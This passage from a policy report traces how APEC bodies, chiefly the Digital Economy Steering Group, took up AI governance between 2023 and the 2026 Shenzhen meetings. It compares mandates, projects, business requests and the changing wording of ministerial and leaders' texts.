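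Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names China, Russia and Indonesia among the founders, so at least three APEC members have joined. It does not name the United States as a founder. The agreement's stated aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair".

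The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But in 2023 China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern AI. WAICO is independent and has its headquarters in Shanghai, though its members have pledged to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter.

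## What the Digital Economy Steering Group was asked to do and did

APEC's practical work on AI in 2023 and 2024 took place in workshops and officials' meetings rather than at the summits. APEC's leaders never asked the Digital Economy Steering Group (DESG) to lead this work, although it was the obvious body to do so. In both years' declarations, they called on economies to carry out the digital roadmap, AIDER, but did not name the group or give it a task on AI.

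### A mandate older than the AI boom

The DESG dates from the senior officials' concluding meeting in Port Moresby in 2018. According to APEC's *Digital Economy Steering Group* (2020), it replaced an ad hoc group on the internet economy and a steering group on electronic commerce. It therefore both advises senior officials on the roadmap and reports to APEC's Committee on Trade and Investment on e-commerce and digital trade.

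The roadmap's eleven focus areas are digital infrastructure, interoperability, broadband access, government policy frameworks, regulatory cooperation, adoption of new technologies, trust and security, data flows, measurement, inclusiveness, and e-commerce. AI is not one of them, but APEC treated the roadmap as "a living document" from the start and expected new topics to arise, so the DESG could take up AI without a new mandate. Its work program splits the focus areas into 56 priority areas. Area 6(c) is to identify new technological trends, "e.g. AI, 5G, blockchain", and their uses under the roadmap.

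The DESG was allowed to work on AI, but nobody gave it an order to do so comparable to the one leaders gave on privacy. In 2011, leaders issued a directive to implement the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a system in which an outside assessor certifies that a company's handling of personal data meets a common set of rules. The DESG's privacy subgroup now looks after the system.

The Republic of Korea's 2024 application for APEC funds for a DESG project on AI and trade supports this. Korea had good reason to cite an instruction to the DESG if there was one. According to APEC's project database (APEC, 2024), it cited the roadmap, the ministers' 2023 remark about discussions on AI, the trade ministers' encouragement in May 2024 to keep exchanging views, and a recommendation from the APEC Business Advisory Council (ABAC). None of these was an instruction to the DESG to work on AI.

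### What officials discussed in Seattle

The trade committee had the highest ambitions for AI in APEC's 2023 meetings. That August it held a policy dialogue on digital trade in Seattle, where Stephanie Bell of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, gave the keynote. According to APEC (2023), she said responsible use of AI could greatly raise productivity but could hurt economies that had invested heavily in work about to be automated. She urged governments and businesses to avoid an abrupt transition and to listen to workers. A panel of AI entrepreneurs then discussed governance frameworks and training.

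The committee's chair, Blake Van Velden, wanted the dialogue to produce ideas for new work, including some that "could eventually lead to consensus-based norms and principles". The goal was distant, but it went further than the ministers' passing mention of AI discussions in November.

The DESG held its own plenary in Seattle on 11 August. Chinese Taipei's delegates described it in a Chinese-language trip report, *出席亞太經濟合作（APEC）第三次資深官員會議（SOM3）數位經濟指導小組（DESG）第2次會議出國報告* (莊, 黃 and colleagues, 2023). All 21 economies attended except Brunei and Papua New Guinea. AI came up mostly when governments reported on their own projects. Thailand had held a symposium on AI skills in Bangkok in May. Peru proposed a study of how AI could improve product recalls. Chile updated the privacy subgroup on its comparison of ways to detect and prevent bias in AI systems.

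APEC's research arm, the Policy Support Unit, gave the most critical assessment. Its presenters told the plenary that AI could make government more efficient but handled ideas such as fairness, cause and effect, and cultural differences poorly. They also warned that developers' biases could affect the results. They advised economies to set up governance frameworks and suggested UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as a good starting point. 莊 and colleagues do not record any decision in response.

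Their report also shows how hard it can be to agree even on small matters. The United States and China both wanted a vacant vice-chair post in the privacy subgroup. Members could not settle the matter in Seattle and agreed to keep discussing it between meetings.

### Sixteen entries out of 115 initiatives

The DESG's yearly report to senior officials is the best single record of what APEC did. For APEC's *Digital Economy Steering Group 2024 Report* (2024), the group collected 115 initiatives from 23 APEC groups and sorted them under the roadmap's focus areas. The total is a rough measure of activity, since Digital Week counts as three initiatives and the annex sometimes lists a workshop and its resulting publication separately.

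Sixteen entries in the annex mention AI. Five have it in their titles:

| Activity | Lead group | Focus area |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop on public-private partnership on AI, August 2024 | DESG | interoperability |
| Workshop on adapting qualifications to AI, August 2024 | human resources | interoperability |
| Workshop on AI in assessing atmospheric corrosion, July 2024 | science and technology | adoption of new technologies |
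| Forum on AI-driven green jobs, September 2024 | human resources | inclusiveness |
| Report on AI-enabled vocational training, from a 2023 workshop | economic cooperation; small business | inclusiveness |

Only the first was a DESG project. Its purpose was to promote innovation and growth through AI and cooperation between governments and companies, and the project description does not mention risks.

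In most of the other eleven entries, AI is one tool among several. Officials and experts discussed drones and AI that help fishing crews find fish, software that helps doctors read medical images, and AI tools for gathering citizens' views on policy. A few entries are more closely related to governance. The services group published a study of technical standards that included AI as a case study, and the Policy Support Unit wrote about intellectual property problems in the creative industries. Digital Week, held alongside all three rounds of senior officials' meetings, covered AI and trade as well as "digital safety and security and the responsible use of AI". None of the sixteen entries describes work on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities or faults.

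Priority area 6(c), the one that names AI, has no projects listed against it. This is weak evidence that AI was neglected, because the DESG left 25 of its 56 priority areas blank, including three of the four on data flows, and filed the AI workshops elsewhere. But it does suggest that nobody was responsible for following AI as a subject in its own right. Each group looked at AI where it touched its own field, and the DESG compiled the results afterwards.

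In the report's three-page main text, the DESG discusses inclusion, e-commerce and green technology at some length, but mentions AI only in connection with the workshop on corrosion. It also identifies measurement of the digital economy as a weak area, with only one project in 2024, and had given the subject its own agenda item at the August plenary. Russia had complained about that gap in Seattle a year earlier. The group could therefore respond when it saw a focus area falling behind, but it had no focus area for AI in which to notice a shortfall.

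Peru's product-recall study and Chile's work on bias do not appear in the 2024 annex. The governments may have dropped them or had nothing to list that year.

### Korea's project on AI and trade

Korea's project came closest to addressing what APEC should do about AI. Its budget was 220,159, almost exactly half from APEC and half from co-funding. The database entry gives no currency, but APEC normally budgets in US dollars. Australia, Chile, Japan, Malaysia, Peru, the Philippines and Chinese Taipei co-sponsored the project, but the United States and China did not.

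In return for this money, Korea promised to hold a one-day workshop in the third quarter of 2025 and to produce a research paper of at least 30 pages at its own expense. The workshop was to cover AI in customs and other trade procedures, cooperation on AI standards, and the differences between economies' rules. The paper would review principles from bodies such as the G20, the UN and the WTO, and suggest what APEC could usefully add. Korea expected to finish by the end of June 2026. It also said APEC might later produce guidance on good practice for AI in trade.

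Korea wrote in its summary that the project would help foster AI's "safe, secure and trustworthy development". That phrase is missing from the leaders' and ministers' texts, but by 2024 it had appeared in an APEC proposal for a project that eight economies supported. A project proposal doesn't carry the authority of a consensus statement, and the proposing government chooses its words. Still, the phrase's appearance there makes it harder to believe that the officials who dealt with digital matters didn't know it.

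The trade ministers' wording of May 2024 was weak, but within months Korea quoted it in the application to justify spending APEC's money.

### What business leaders had asked for

ABAC (2023) had set out a much fuller program in its November 2023 statement on AI. It named risks that the ministers did not, including disinformation, biased training data, surveillance, and damage to jobs and intellectual property. It also made nine requests of APEC's economies, including policies with "appropriate guardrails", consultation to keep AI rules from diverging, monitoring of AI's effects on industries and workers, training for economies that needed it, and a yearly meeting of ministers responsible for digital technology and AI.

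By the end of 2024, APEC had made the most progress on training, which its workshops do well. It had not agreed on any framework for governing AI. Korea's comparison of existing rules had not begun, and the ministerial meeting had not taken place. Some of ABAC's requests, such as encouraging "responsible innovation", were nearly as vague as the ministers' language.

ABAC may have influenced the 2023 leaders' declaration more than it appears. In its report to leaders that year, which Korea quotes in its application, ABAC wrote that generative AI called for "a proactive, concerted, and collaborative policy response". The leaders promised to explore "a concerted and collaborative policy response" on digital technology. Those words are missing from the G20's New Delhi sentence, which otherwise closely matches the leaders' sentence. Most likely, the drafters combined two passages about AI, one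 from the G20 and one from ABAC, and removed AI from both. If so, they had AI in mind and chose the words "digital technology" deliberately.

### From Incheon to Shenzhen

In August 2025, Korea hosted the first APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting in Incheon, giving ABAC the ministerial meeting it had asked for. That autumn in Gyeongju, leaders issued a separate text on AI, the APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030. They open it by recognizing AI's potential "to fundamentally reshape economies worldwide" (APEC, 2025). The opening is about innovation, productivity and growth, much like the one sentence leaders gave AI in Lima a year earlier. Eduardo Pedrosa, who heads the APEC Secretariat, later called the initiative "a practical framework" for sharing expertise and building skills, as APEC reported.

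The digital and AI ministers met again in Chengdu, China, on 23 July 2026. Their statement (APEC, 2026) goes further on risk than the 2023 and 2024 texts. They acknowledge "the deliberate misuse of AI" alongside data breaches and online scams, and call for cooperation on innovation that addresses these risks. All three are things people do with or to technology, and the ministers do not mention that an AI system might itself behave in ways its developers did not intend.

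The ministers also commend the DESG and its telecommunications counterpart, and encourage them to explore further ways to use digital technologies and AI "to empower the Asia-Pacific community". The request does not mention safety.

The next day, an AI forum that China hosted in the same city gave the group a more definite task. In the forum's statement, published by the Cyberspace Administration of China as *APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明* (2026), the member economies agree to hold AI policy dialogues on innovation, adoption, access and emerging issues during the DESG's plenary meetings. This gave AI a regular place on the agenda, eight years after officials agreed to create the group. The statement does not require the group to produce principles or report on risks.

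The adjectives changed more than the tasks did:

| Text | How it describes AI or its use |
|---|---|
| Ministers, 2023 | no description |
| Leaders, 2023 | AI not named |
| Ministers, 2024 | "an important tool"; "responsible" applies to new technologies generally |
| Leaders, 2024 | has "potential" |
| Leaders' AI Initiative, 2025 | can "fundamentally reshape economies" |
| Digital and AI ministers, 2026 | "responsible" adoption; "human-centered" products; "secure, reliable and resilient" use |
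| Chengdu AI forum, 2026 | "secure" development and deployment; "responsible" adoption |

APEC now applies "responsible" and "secure" directly to AI, which the 2024 ministers had avoided. APEC (2026) summed up the forum's aim as AI that is "secure, responsible and inclusive". "Safe" is rarer. The Chengdu ministers want a "safe, secure, reliable, trusted and resilient digital environment", but they don't apply the full list to AI. Translation may explain part of the difference. The Chinese version of the forum's statement uses *anquan* (安全), which can mean "safe" or "secure", and the English has "secure".

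Chen Xu, who chaired the senior officials' meetings for China, said members were focused on AI's safe deployment and responsible application and had reached an "important consensus", according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). Chen spoke on 17 November, two days before the leaders adopted their texts in Shenzhen. Chen was speaking as chair, so the remarks show how the host wanted the year's work to be seen and are not agreed wording.

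On 19 November, leaders adopted texts including the *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* and a statement on technology and jobs, which Xinhua published as *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026). APEC also lists a *2026 APEC Leaders' Declaration*. The jobs statement has the kind of broad title that the San Francisco drafters preferred in 2023. None of the three titles includes AI, although the ministers in Chengdu had put it in the name of their meeting.
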